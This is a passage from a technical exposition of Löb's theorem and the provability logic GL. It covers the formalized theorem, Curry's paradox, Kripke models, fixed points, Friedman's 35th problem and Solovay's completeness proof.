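4. PA ⊢ □_T ⊥ → □φ, because □_T ⊥ is □(¬φ → ⊥), and ¬φ → ⊥ implies φ. This uses D1 and D2.
5. T ⊢ ¬□_T ⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. T is inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem for T.
7. PA ⊢ φ, because PA together with ¬φ yields a contradiction.

Line 4 is easy to leave out, but the argument needs it to get from PA's □ to T's □_T, because Gödel's theorem rules out a consistent theory that proves its *own* consistency. This step works here because φ is the sentence whose negation we added. *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, goes from line 3 directly to line 6, on the grounds that T proves ¬□φ and also refutes φ. That isn't enough, because a consistent theory can prove that PA does not prove some sentence the theory refutes. For example, PA+1 proves ¬□⊥ and refutes ⊥, and it is consistent if PA is sound.

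Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem for PA is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, Löb's theorem gives that if PA ⊢ ¬□⊥, then PA ⊢ ⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA alone gives only the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. To get Löb's theorem for every φ, we need Gödel's theorem for every theory PA + ¬φ.

Logicians give different accounts of this second proof's origin. Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, notes that Torkel Franzén credited Kreisel, while Smorynski knew of no discovery earlier than Saul Kripke's in 1967. In the same mailing-list discussion, Heck reports that George Boolos remembered Kripke showing him the argument in 1966 and said the conversation had largely sparked his interest in provability logic.

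### The formalized theorem

Löb's theorem is a fact about PA that we establish from outside: if a proof of one sentence exists, then so does a proof of another. PA also proves the corresponding sentence of arithmetic, for every φ:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

One way to show this is to repeat the thirteen lines inside PA. Halbach and Visser give a shorter route, which applies Löb's theorem to the very sentence we want. Let λ be □(□φ → φ) → □φ. It is enough to show that PA ⊢ □λ → λ, so reason in PA and assume □λ and □(□φ → φ), with □φ as the goal:

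1. □□(□φ → φ), from the second assumption by D3.
2. □□φ, from □λ and line 1 by D2.
3. □φ, from the second assumption and line 2 by D2.

This proves □λ → λ with no assumptions left, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ λ.

The formalized version implies the original. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) by D1, PA ⊢ □φ by the formalized theorem, and PA ⊢ φ by the hypothesis.

The formalized version is useful when we don't have a proof of □φ → φ but can derive, under some assumption, that one exists. Suppose PA proves α → □(□φ → φ), where α is a sentence about what some other program does. PA may not prove □φ → φ, so we can't apply the original theorem, but the formalized theorem gives PA ⊢ α → □φ. Since the formalized theorem is itself a theorem of PA, we can also apply D1 to it and use it inside further boxes.

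Setting φ = ⊥ gives PA ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. By contraposition, PA also proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. PA therefore proves its own second incompleteness theorem, as Japaridze and de Jongh point out in *The Logic of Provability* (1998).

Löb's 1955 paper states and proves only the original version of the theorem, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits the paper with the formalized version. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the formalized version first appeared as a principle of modal logic in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

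### Curry's paradox

Replacing "provable" with "true" in ψ gives a sentence that seems to let us prove anything. Löb's paper includes the argument, again at the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then, as B states, if B is true, so is A. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Löb notes that the argument never uses the word "not", so it can also be used to test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

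The logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) traces the modern family of such paradoxes to his paper and Löb's. Some authors have called Curry's paradox "Löb's paradox".

Graham Priest sets the two derivations side by side in *Inference* (2021). In the version below, C is Curry's sentence and True(C) means that C is true.

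| Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|
| C ↔ (True(C) → φ) | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) |
| True(C) → (True(C) → φ) | □ψ → (□ψ → □φ) |
| True(C) → φ | □ψ → □φ |
| (nothing further needed) | □ψ → φ, by the hypothesis □φ → φ |
| C, and so True(C) | ψ, and so □ψ |
| φ | φ |

The derivations differ in the second row. Curry's argument uses the principle that a sentence is true exactly if what it states is the case, which gives True(C) → C. The corresponding principle for provability would be □ψ → ψ, an instance of reflection, which PA does not prove in general. D2 and D3 yield only a weaker statement, in which φ still has a box in front of it. To remove the box, Löb's proof needs □φ → φ as a hypothesis, and PA proves this hypothesis only if it proves φ, so the proof never yields a sentence that PA could not prove anyway.

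If PA is consistent, Curry's argument shows that no formula True(x) satisfies PA ⊢ True(⌜χ⌝) ↔ χ for every sentence χ. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would supply Curry's sentence C, PA could carry out the steps in the left-hand column, and PA would prove every sentence. This result is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

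Priest is not content with this diagnosis. People who block Curry's paradox by restricting the principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true, whereas every instance of □φ → φ is true and merely unprovable. He argues that an axiom system meant to capture the truths of arithmetic ought to be able to prove them, and that the fault may lie in the logic. Two rules in the proof are open to suspicion:

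- *Contraction* goes from A → (A → B) to A → B, and it is part of the step to line 8.
- *Modus ponens* goes from A and A → B to B, and it gives line 13.

Some theories of arithmetic without modus ponens prove every truth of arithmetic and every instance of reflection. They also prove some contradictions, including both G and ¬G, but they do not prove every sentence. Priest notes that nobody knows whether they prove the Henkin sentence.

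This is a real alternative for a philosopher of mathematics, but it does not affect results about PA, whose logic includes both rules. It does show that the lines marked "logic" in the table are also assumptions, and that a program with a nonstandard proof system would have to satisfy them.

### Assuming □φ → φ

Löb's theorem applies to a sentence φ only if PA proves □φ → φ; it is not enough for □φ → φ to be true. A common mistake is to argue that because PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, and so by Löb's theorem PA proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample. PA proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it also proves that □G → G is equivalent to □G → ¬□G, which is equivalent to ¬□G and therefore to G. So □G → G, the reflection principle for G, is true but unprovable in PA, like G itself.

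A subtler mistake is to take □φ → φ as a temporary assumption in a PA proof, cite Löb's theorem to get φ, and then discharge the assumption. This would give

(□φ → φ) → φ

as a theorem of PA for every φ. With φ = ⊥ the formula is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency, which a Σ1-sound theory does not do.

The line-by-line proof shows what went wrong. If □φ → φ is only an assumption, then lines 10 and 11 depend on it, and PA has derived ψ under that assumption without proving it outright. Line 12 then applies D1 to ψ. D1 is a rule about sentences that PA proves with no assumptions left, so this step is invalid. We can repair the argument by also assuming that □φ → φ is provable:

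PA ⊢ (□φ → φ) ∧ □(□φ → φ) → φ.

Here the formalized theorem gives □φ from the second assumption, and the first assumption then gives φ. Checking a proof of this type requires finding every use of D1 and asking whether the sentence it is applied to still depends on an assumption.

We can add □φ → φ to PA as an axiom, even for every φ at once, and the new theory is sound if PA is. Adding it only for φ = ⊥ gives PA+1, which proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because □ still stands for provability in PA, while the theorem for PA+1 concerns provability in PA+1. If a theory proved □φ → φ for every φ, with □ standing for its own provability, it would prove every φ and so be inconsistent. Citing Löb's theorem therefore requires checking that the box in the hypothesis refers to the same theory that proves the hypothesis.

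### A computer-checked version

The Lean development by Saitou and Noguchi makes these requirements explicit. It first proves an abstract version of Löb's theorem, without a particular provability formula or any coding of proofs as numbers. It derives both the original theorem and the formalized one from only the diagonal lemma and conditions D1, D2 and D3 on the provability predicate. Neither theorem, as stated in the code, assumes that the theory is consistent or sound.

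The abstract version also allows for two theories, one contained in the other. The predicate describes proofs in the larger theory, and the smaller theory proves facts about the predicate. The original theorem concerns what the larger theory proves, while the smaller theory is enough to prove the formalized theorem. *Theory Loeb* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an older development in the proof assistant Isabelle, separates the theories in a similar way. According to a comment in its code, a stronger variant, with the hypothesis proved in the main theory and the conclusion in the basic one, seems impossible.

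To apply the abstract version to arithmetic, Saitou and Noguchi verified its assumptions for the standard provability formula. They did this in IΣ1, a theory weaker than PA that has basic axioms for addition, multiplication and order but allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. IΣ1 is enough because formulas and proofs are finite objects built up step by step, and reasoning about them requires only simple inductions.

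Writing out formal derivations in IΣ1 would have meant working with a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. The Lean formalization avoids most of this by reasoning about an arbitrary structure that satisfies the axioms of IΣ1. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, any sentence true in all such structures has a proof in IΣ1.

The result covers every theory T that extends IΣ1 and whose axioms a program can recognise:

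- If T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.
- IΣ1 ⊢ □_T(□_T φ → φ) → □_T φ.

Here □_T is the standard formula for provability in T. Löb's theorem applies to PA and to each PA+n. It also applies to PA with the false axiom □⊥, since the proof does not assume that T is sound. So an agent that searches for proofs in any of these theories is subject to the theorem.

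## Calculating in the Gödel–Löb modal logic

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only D1, D2, D3, a diagonal sentence and propositional logic. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, expresses these facts as a few axioms and rules for □. A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, and when the formula contains no propositional letters, a person can do this by hand with a small table.

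The formulas of GL consist of letters p, q, r, …, the constant ⊥, the propositional connectives and □. We write ⊤ for ¬⊥ and ◇A for ¬□¬A. A realization * assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each letter, leaves ⊥ and the connectives unchanged, and turns □A into the sentence □(A*), where □ stands for provability in PA. For example, if p* is Gödel's sentence G, then (□p → p)* is □G → G.

### Axioms, rules and their counterparts in PA

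GL has three kinds of axioms and two rules, and each corresponds to a fact about PA:

| GL | PA |
|---|---|
| all propositional tautologies | PA's logic includes propositional logic |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| □(□A → A) → □A (Löb's axiom) | the formalized version of Löb's theorem |
| modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B | PA has the same rule |
| necessitation: from A, infer □A | D1 |

This correspondence proves that GL is arithmetically sound, meaning that if GL ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ A* for every realization *. Under any realization, each line of a GL derivation becomes a sentence that PA proves. One GL derivation therefore gives infinitely many proofs in PA.

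The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem □◇A → □B as an example of how GL differs from better-known modal logics. The theorem formalizes the corollary that PA, if consistent, proves no sentence of the form ¬□ψ. In GL, □◇A implies □¬□⊥, which implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and □⊥ implies □B.

Like D1, necessitation applies only to theorems, and GL does not prove p → □p.

Arithmetical soundness is also only a one-way implication, from provability in GL to provability in PA. GL does not prove □p → p, yet PA proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ that PA proves. If GL does not prove A, we need Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem to conclude that there is a realization for which PA does not prove A*.

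### Where D3 went

The table has no row for D3, which corresponds to the formula □A → □□A, or "axiom 4" in modal logic. GL proves this formula from Löb's axiom. Write B for A ∧ □A:

1. A → (□B → B). If □B holds, then so does □A, and together with A this is B.
2. □A → □(□B → B), from 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□B → B) → □B, which is Löb's axiom for B.
4. □B → □□A, because B implies □A.
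5. □A → □□A, from 2, 3 and 4.

Deriving D3 from Löb's axiom saves no work in arithmetic, even though D3 was the hardest of the three conditions to establish. GL can assume Löb's axiom because PA proves the formalized theorem, and that proof uses D3. Anyone with a new provability formula has to establish D1, D2 and either D3 or the formalized theorem. If they establish D3, the diagonal lemma yields Löb's theorem. If they establish the formalized theorem instead, the five lines above yield D3. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, so the formalized theorem must fail for it too.

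Replacing Löb's axiom with axiom 4 gives the logic K4, which expresses only D1, D2 and D3. K4 does not prove Löb's axiom because none of its axioms reflects the diagonal lemma. Adding Löb's theorem to K4 as a rule (from □A → A, infer A) recovers GL, because the short derivation of the formalized theorem from the original uses only that rule and the three conditions.

### Kripke models

Finding derivations like these by hand is awkward. It is usually easier to look for a model in which the formula fails.

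A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that fixes which worlds each world can reach, and a choice of which sentence letters hold at each world. The Boolean connectives have their usual meaning at each world. □A holds at a world w if A holds at every world that w can reach. A world that reaches no worlds is a dead end, and □A holds there for every A, including ⊥. The worlds and the relation alone form a frame. A formula is valid on a frame if it holds at every world under every choice of which letters hold where.

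The distribution axiom is valid on every frame, and necessitation and modus ponens preserve validity. Löb's axiom is more demanding. It is valid on exactly the frames with two properties:

- The relation is transitive: if w reaches v and v reaches u, then w reaches u.
- There is no infinite chain of worlds in which each reaches the next. A world that reaches itself already gives such a chain, since the chain can repeat it forever.

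To see that the two properties are enough, suppose that □(□A → A) holds at w but □A does not. Then w reaches a world where A fails. If that world reaches another one where A fails, we move to it and repeat the step. By transitivity, w reaches every world we visit, and since there is no infinite chain, we stop at some world v. A fails at v but holds at every world v reaches, so □A holds at v. But w reaches v, so □A → A also holds at v. It follows that A holds at v, which is a contradiction.

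Both properties are also necessary. Given an infinite chain, let p fail at the worlds of the chain and hold everywhere else. Then □p → p holds at every world, because □p fails along the chain and p holds off it. So □(□p → p) holds at the first world of the chain, but □p does not. If transitivity fails, there are worlds w, v and u such that w reaches v and v reaches u, but w doesn't reach u. Let p fail only at v and u. Again □(□p → p) holds at w and □p fails there.

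A model with a single world that reaches itself, and where p is false, shows that K4 is weaker than GL. The model's frame is transitive, so axiom 4 is valid on it, but Löb's axiom fails.

### Segerberg's theorem and the decision procedure

Arguments about frames show that GL proves nothing that fails on a frame of this kind. The converse is a theorem that Krister Segerberg proved in 1971, and that Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segerberg was unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic. For finite frames, having no infinite chain just means (given transitivity) that no world reaches itself, and finite frames suffice:

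**Segerberg's theorem.** GL ⊢ A if and only if A is valid on every finite transitive frame in which no world reaches itself.

We can even restrict the frames to trees, where worlds branch out from a root and never merge again.

In their proof, Japaridze and de Jongh build a countermodel out of formulas. Suppose GL does not prove A, and let Φ be the finite set of A's subformulas and their negations. The worlds are the subsets of Φ that are consistent in GL and as large as possible. A world w reaches v if v contains both D and □D for every □D in w, and also contains some □C that w lacks. The last condition prevents a world from reaching itself. A letter holds at the worlds that contain it.

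It remains to show that a formula in Φ holds at exactly the worlds that contain it. The only case that is not routine is when w lacks □C, where we must show that w reaches a world containing ¬C. We look for a world that contains □C and ¬C, along with D and □D for every □D in w. Such a world exists if these formulas are consistent. If they were inconsistent, GL could derive □C → C from the formulas D and □D. It could then derive □(□C → C) from the formulas □D alone, and □C by Löb's axiom, so w would contain □C, contrary to assumption. Finally, some world contains ¬A, so A fails there.

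The more common method in modal logic builds worlds from all formulas at once, and for GL it breaks down. Consider the infinite list

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …

The whole list would require an infinite chain, but any finite part of it holds at some world in a suitable model. A derivation uses only finitely many formulas, so GL cannot derive a contradiction from the list.

The countermodel also gives a decision procedure. Each step along a chain adds at least one boxed formula and loses none, so if A has m boxed subformulas, no chain has more than m + 1 worlds. A program can search trees of that depth one branch at a time, discarding each branch when it is done. If it finds no tree where A fails, GL proves A. The search can take exponential time, but it needs only memory polynomial in the length of A, so the problem is in the complexity class PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy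 states that it is PSPACE-complete, which means that no problem in PSPACE is harder.

Countermodels are often small. One for □p ∨ □¬p has a root that reaches two dead ends, with p true at only one of them, so neither disjunct holds at the root. Software can handle bigger formulas. Saitou and Noguchi list several automated solvers and computer-checked treatments of GL's models, including work by Harrison, by Goré and Kelly, and by Maggesi and Perini Brogi.

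### Solving self-referential equations

The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence that satisfies a given equivalence, but little other information about that sentence. If the equivalence is modal, we can often use GL to work out everything we want to know. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the main result, the fixed point theorem, in 1975.

**Fixed-point theorem.** Suppose that every occurrence of p in A(p) lies inside a box. Then there is a formula B, containing only letters from A(p) other than p, such that GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

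**Uniqueness theorem.** If A(p) meets the same condition and the letter q does not occur in A(p), then GL proves that p ↔ A(p), □(p ↔ A(p)), q ↔ A(q) and □(q ↔ A(q)) together imply p ↔ q.

Japaridze and de Jongh credit the first proof of uniqueness to Claudio Bernardi. Uniqueness is easy to see in Kripke models. At a dead end, every boxed formula holds, so A(p) and A(q) have the same value, and p and q agree. At any other world, the value of A(p) depends on p only through the worlds that this one reaches, so if p and q agree at all of those, they agree here too. Since no chain is infinite, p and q agree at every world.

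The condition on boxes matters. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

Suppose that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ A*(ψ), where ψ is a sentence produced by the diagonal lemma and A*(ψ) is the realization of A(p) with ψ for p. By D1, PA also proves that this equivalence is provable. Let B* be the realization of the fixed point. By arithmetical soundness, PA proves B* ↔ A*(B*), and by D1 it proves that this equivalence is provable too. The uniqueness theorem then gives PA ⊢ ψ ↔ B*. So ψ is provably equivalent to a sentence written without self-reference, whichever construction produced ψ. This holds for the ordinary provability formula but can fail for Rosser's or Kreisel's formulas, as their inequivalent Henkin sentences show.

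Four equations cover the sentences that have come up so far, plus one new one:

| Equation | Solution | Status in PA |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | provable |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | true, neither provable nor refutable |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | false, neither provable nor refutable |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q | provable exactly when q is |

We can check a solution by substituting it for p. The first row, which again answers Henkin's question, requires ⊤ ↔ □⊤, and this follows immediately by necessitation.

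The second and third rows use the same theorem, □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because ⊥ implies anything, and the right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom for ⊥. The second row is Gödel's sentence G, which is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. The third row is a sentence equivalent to its own refutability, which makes it equivalent to the inconsistency of PA.

The fourth row is the sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem, with q for φ. We need □(□q → q) ↔ □q. One direction is Löb's axiom, and the other holds because q implies □q → q. Replacing □(□q → q) with □q turns the right-hand side of the equation into □q → q, as required. So the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ" is equivalent to reflection for φ.

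If the right-hand side is a single boxed formula □C(p), replacing p with ⊤ inside the box gives the solution, □C(⊤). The first row gives □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, and the third gives □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. For the other two rows, let r stand for the boxed part, □p. The fourth equation becomes p ↔ (r → q), so r ↔ □(r → q). The solution for r is □(⊤ → q), or □q, and so p is □q → q. The second equation yields r ↔ □¬r in the same way, so r is □⊥ and p is ¬□⊥.

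The rule works because of how □C(⊤) behaves in a model. Call it D, and compare D with □C(D) at a world w:

- If D holds at w, axiom 4 makes it hold at every world w reaches. D has the same values as ⊤ there, so C(D) has the same values as C(⊤), and □C(D) holds at w.
- If D fails at w, then w reaches a world where C(⊤) fails. Pick one that reaches no other such world. D holds there and at every world beyond it, so C(D) agrees with C(⊤) and fails. Hence □C(D) fails at w.

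When p occurs inside several different boxes, an algorithm can eliminate the boxed parts one after another. The theorem also extends to systems of equations in several unknowns, as the Alignment Forum's page *fixed point theorem of provability logic* mentions. Two programs that each search for proofs about the other produce such a system.

Japaridze and de Jongh regard the theorem as in one sense a negative result, because diagonalizing a purely modal formula produces no sentence with essentially new properties, apart from Gödel's and Löb's. This is one reason logicians turn to Rosser's device of comparing which of two proofs comes first, a comparison that □ alone cannot express.

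### Formulas without letters

A closed formula is built only from ⊥, the connectives and □, as in ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ → □⊥. Every realization turns a given closed formula into the same sentence, so we can ask whether the formula is true and whether PA proves it.

For closed formulas, a single frame replaces all the trees. Its worlds are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each number reaches exactly the smaller ones. So □A holds at n exactly when A holds at every number smaller than n. At 0 every boxed formula holds. □⊥ holds only at 0, □□⊥ holds only at 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, holds at exactly the numbers below n.

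One frame is enough because the value of a closed formula at a world in a finite tree depends only on the world's rank, which is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts there. A world of rank n reaches only worlds of smaller rank, including at least one of each along its longest chain. Since a closed formula has no letters to distinguish worlds of equal rank, it has the same value at all worlds of rank n as at the number n. By Segerberg's theorem, GL therefore proves a closed formula exactly when it holds at every number.

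We only have to check finitely many numbers. A boxed formula that fails at n also fails at every larger number, so its value changes at most once. The values of the boxed subformulas at n determine their values at n + 1, because □B holds at n + 1 exactly if □B and B both hold at n. Once two neighbouring columns of the table agree on all boxed subformulas, every later column agrees with them. With k different boxed subformulas, this happens by column k, and the value of the whole formula is constant from there on.

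Here is the calculation for □(□□⊥ → □⊥) → □⊥:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | true |
| □(□□⊥ → □⊥) | true | true | false | false | false |
| **□(□□⊥ → □⊥) → □⊥** | true | **false** | true | true | true |

Columns 2 and 3 agree on the three boxed formulas, so the calculation can stop. The formula is false at 1, so GL does not prove it, and its value settles to "true". Its row is identical to the row for □□⊥ → □⊥, so GL proves the two formulas equivalent.

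The same table can be used to solve an equation in one unknown p without algebra, provided that p occurs only inside boxes and the equation contains no other letters. For p ↔ ¬□p, □p holds at 0, so p is false there. At 1 and every later number, □p fails because p is false at 0, so p is true. The resulting row, "false, true, true, …", is the row for ¬□⊥, the solution found above.

### From the settled value to truth

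The numbers in the table are worlds of a model, but the settled value also applies to arithmetic, because a closed formula, read as a sentence about the natural numbers, is true exactly if it settles to "true".

For ⊥ this is obvious, and the connectives preserve it. That leaves formulas of the form □B, and there are two cases.

If B holds at every number, GL proves B. PA then proves B by arithmetical soundness, so □B is true. □B also holds at every number, so its value settles to "true".

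If B fails somewhere, let n be the first number where it fails. Then □B holds at 0, 1, …, n and at no larger number, as does □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. So GL proves □B ↔ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, and so does PA. Since □B settles to "false", we have to show that PA does not prove B. Suppose it did. Then PA would prove □B by D1, and hence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. This is a Σ1 sentence, and PA is Σ1-sound, so it would be true, which means that PA would prove □ⁿ⊥. Repeating this step removes the remaining boxes and gives PA ⊢ ⊥, which is impossible.

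Only the second case uses Σ1-soundness, and consistency would not be enough. If we read □ as provability in Θ, the consistent theory that adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA, then □□⊥ is true, but its value in the table settles to "false". Japaridze and de Jongh classify theories by their height, which is n if ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true and ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is false. Θ has height 1, and for a theory of height n the true closed formulas are those that hold at the number n. The settled value is correct for theories of infinite height. These include all Σ1-sound theories and some Σ1-unsound ones, so the argument needs slightly less than Σ1-soundness.

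The argument also shows that PA proves a closed formula exactly when GL does. If the formula fails at some number, putting □ in front of it gives a formula that settles to "false" and is therefore false. A closed formula is thus true exactly when its row in the table settles to "true", and provable exactly when the row contains no "false" at all.

It also finds the first theory in the tower above PA that proves a truth that PA cannot prove. PA+n is equivalent to PA with the added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves A exactly if PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → A, that is, if A holds at n and at every larger number. The formula in the example last fails at 1, so PA+2 proves it, while PA and PA+1 do not.

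### Friedman's problem

The decision problem for closed formulas is older than Solovay's theorem. In problem 35 of his 1975 list of 102 problems in mathematical logic, Harvey Friedman considered the sentences built from "PA is consistent" by negation, conjunction and the step from A to "PA + A is consistent". He asked whether a program can decide which of them are true. In modal notation these sentences are closed formulas, with ¬□⊥ for "PA is consistent" and ◇A for "PA + A is consistent".

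George Boolos announced a positive answer the same year in "Friedman's 35th Problem Has an Affirmative Solution" (listed in the Philosophie.ch bibliography). He published the proof in *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* (Boolos 1976). *The Logic of Correct Models* (Aguilera and Pakhomov 2024) also credits independent solutions to Johan van Benthem and, jointly, to Bernardi and Franco Montagna.

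Boolos used iterated consistency statements instead of a table. He gives the result in modal form in the chapter *On GL* of his later textbook *The Logic of Provability*: GL proves every closed formula equivalent to a propositional combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥. The table also yields this theorem, since each boxed closed formula either holds everywhere, like ⊤, or has the same row as some □ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

All of this uses only arithmetical soundness (which rests on the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem), Segerberg's theorem (which is only about models), and the Σ1-soundness of PA. It does not depend on Solovay's theorem. Solovay's construction is needed when a formula contains sentence letters and one wants a realization of it that PA does not prove.

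With letters, the chain of numbers can also give wrong answers. *On the nonexistence of certain normal forms in the logic of provability*, also by Boolos, shows that formulas with even one letter have no comparably simple normal forms in general. For a concrete failure, take the linearity axiom that Aguilera and Pakhomov discuss, with a single kind of box:

□(□p → q) ∨ □(□q ∧ q → p).

The formula holds at every number, regardless of where p and q are true, and replacing p and q with closed formulas always gives a theorem of GL. But GL doesn't prove the formula itself, because the formula fails at a root that reaches two dead ends if q is false at the first, and q is true and p is false at the second. Checking a formula with letters therefore requires searching the branching trees.

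## Solovay's completeness theorem: what it states and how it is proved

If a formula fails in some tree, GL does not prove it. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved that PA then fails to prove at least one of the formula's arithmetical realizations, so GL proves every formula whose realizations are all provable in PA. He called these formulas valid, gave axioms for them, and proved that a program can decide which formulas are valid. He also characterized the formulas whose realizations are all true, whether or not PA proves those realizations.

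**Solovay's theorem for GL.** GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ A* for every realization *.

**Solovay's theorem for S.** S ⊢ A if and only if A* is true for every realization *.

The axioms of the logic S are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. It cannot have necessitation, the rule that infers □A from A. S proves □⊥ → ⊥, so necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), which is false because PA does not prove its own consistency.

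One direction of each theorem is easy. For GL it is arithmetical soundness, and for S it also uses the fact that every sentence □φ → φ is true if PA is sound. To prove the hard direction for GL, we take a formula A that GL does not prove and find arithmetical sentences to substitute for its letters so that PA does not prove the result.

### A function that moves when PA proves it will not stay

Segerberg's theorem gives a finite tree with worlds 1, …, n in which A fails at the root, world 1. Solovay adds a new root, 0, that reaches all the other worlds. He then aims to find a sentence of arithmetic for each world, so that provability in PA relates the sentences as the tree relates the worlds.

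The sentences describe a function h that climbs the tree:

- h(0) = 0.
- If x codes a PA proof of ¬S_z, for some world z that h(x) reaches, then h(x + 1) = z.
- Otherwise h(x + 1) = h(x).

Here S_z is the sentence "h ends at z", which means that h has the value z from some step on. So h moves to a world only when it meets a proof that it will not end there. There is never a choice between two moves, because each proof has only one last line. (We can assume that S₀, …, Sₙ are different sentences.)

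The definition looks circular, since h depends on the codes of S₀, …, Sₙ and these sentences are about h. Solovay used Kleene's recursion theorem here, but a diagonal lemma for several sentences at once is enough. Take any list of codes s₀, …, sₙ, and let h_s be the function that moves to z on a proof of the negation of the sentence with code s_z. This definition is ordinary recursion. Let θᵢ(s₀, …, sₙ) be the formula "h_s ends at i". The lemma then gives sentences with

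PA ⊢ Sᵢ ↔ θᵢ(⌜S₀⌝, …, ⌜Sₙ⌝) for every i.

Self-reference enters the construction only at this point.

### Four facts about the sentences

Japaridze and de Jongh prove the theorem from a list of facts about these sentences. In a slightly condensed form they are:

| | Fact | What its proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | PA proves that exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ holds. | induction |
| (b) | If i reaches j, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ. | provable sentences have arbitrarily long proofs |
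| (c) | If i ≠ 0, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → □(h ends at a world that i reaches). | D1, D2 and a strong form of D3 |
| (d) | S₀ is true, and PA refutes none of S₁, …, Sₙ. | Σ1-soundness |

**(a)** Every move takes h further up a finite tree, so h eventually stays at one node. PA can prove this by induction from the dead ends down to the root.

**(b)** We reason in PA. Suppose that h ends at i, that i reaches j, and that ¬Sⱼ is provable. Adding redundant lines to a proof of ¬Sⱼ gives longer proofs of it, so some proof of ¬Sⱼ has a code larger than the step at which h arrived at i. When h comes to that proof, it moves to j, which contradicts the assumption that it ends at i.

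**(c)** Reason in PA again, and suppose that h ends at i, where i ≠ 0. Two things follow:

- Since h started at 0, it must have moved to i, and it did so on a proof of ¬Sᵢ. So □¬Sᵢ.
- "h reaches i" is a true Σ1 sentence, so it is provable. PA also proves that if h reaches i, it ends at i or at a world that i reaches. By D1 and D2, it is provable that h ends at one of these worlds.

Combining the two with D2 rules out i itself, and what remains is (c).

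The second point uses σ → □σ for the Σ1 sentence σ = "h reaches i". D3 is the special case where σ has the form □φ. Someone who has checked only D1, D2 and D3 for a new provability formula can therefore use every theorem of GL, but cannot yet use this proof that GL is complete for it. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) accordingly includes σ → □σ for all Σ1 sentences among its requirements on the formula.

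**(d)** This argument takes place outside PA. Suppose h leaves 0 and ends at world i. PA proves that h reaches i, because this takes only a finite computation to verify. PA also proves ¬Sᵢ, because h moves to i only when it finds a proof of ¬Sᵢ. So PA proves that h goes on to some world beyond i. This claim is Σ1 and PA is Σ1-sound, so the claim is true, which contradicts the assumption that h ends at i. Hence h never leaves 0, and S₀ is true. If PA refuted Sⱼ for some j ≥ 1, h would move from 0 to j on reaching the refutation, so PA refutes none of these sentences.

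The function h is therefore constant, although PA cannot prove this, as *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) points out. For each of the other worlds, PA cannot disprove that h ends there, and the rest of the proof depends on this.

### From the tree to PA

For each letter p, let p* be the sentence "h ends at one of the worlds 1, …, n where p holds". Formally, p* is the disjunction of the corresponding Sᵢ, or ⊥ if there are none. We now show that for every modal formula B and every world i ≥ 1:

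- if B holds at i, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → B*;
- if B fails at i, then PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬B*.

For letters this follows from (a), and the Boolean connectives are routine. That leaves formulas of the form □C.

Suppose that □C holds at i. Then C holds at every world j that i reaches, and we may assume that PA ⊢ Sⱼ → C* for each of them. So PA proves that if h ends at a world that i reaches, then C*. By D1 and D2, PA also proves that if it is provable that h ends at such a world, then □C*. Together with (c), this gives PA ⊢ Sᵢ → □C*.

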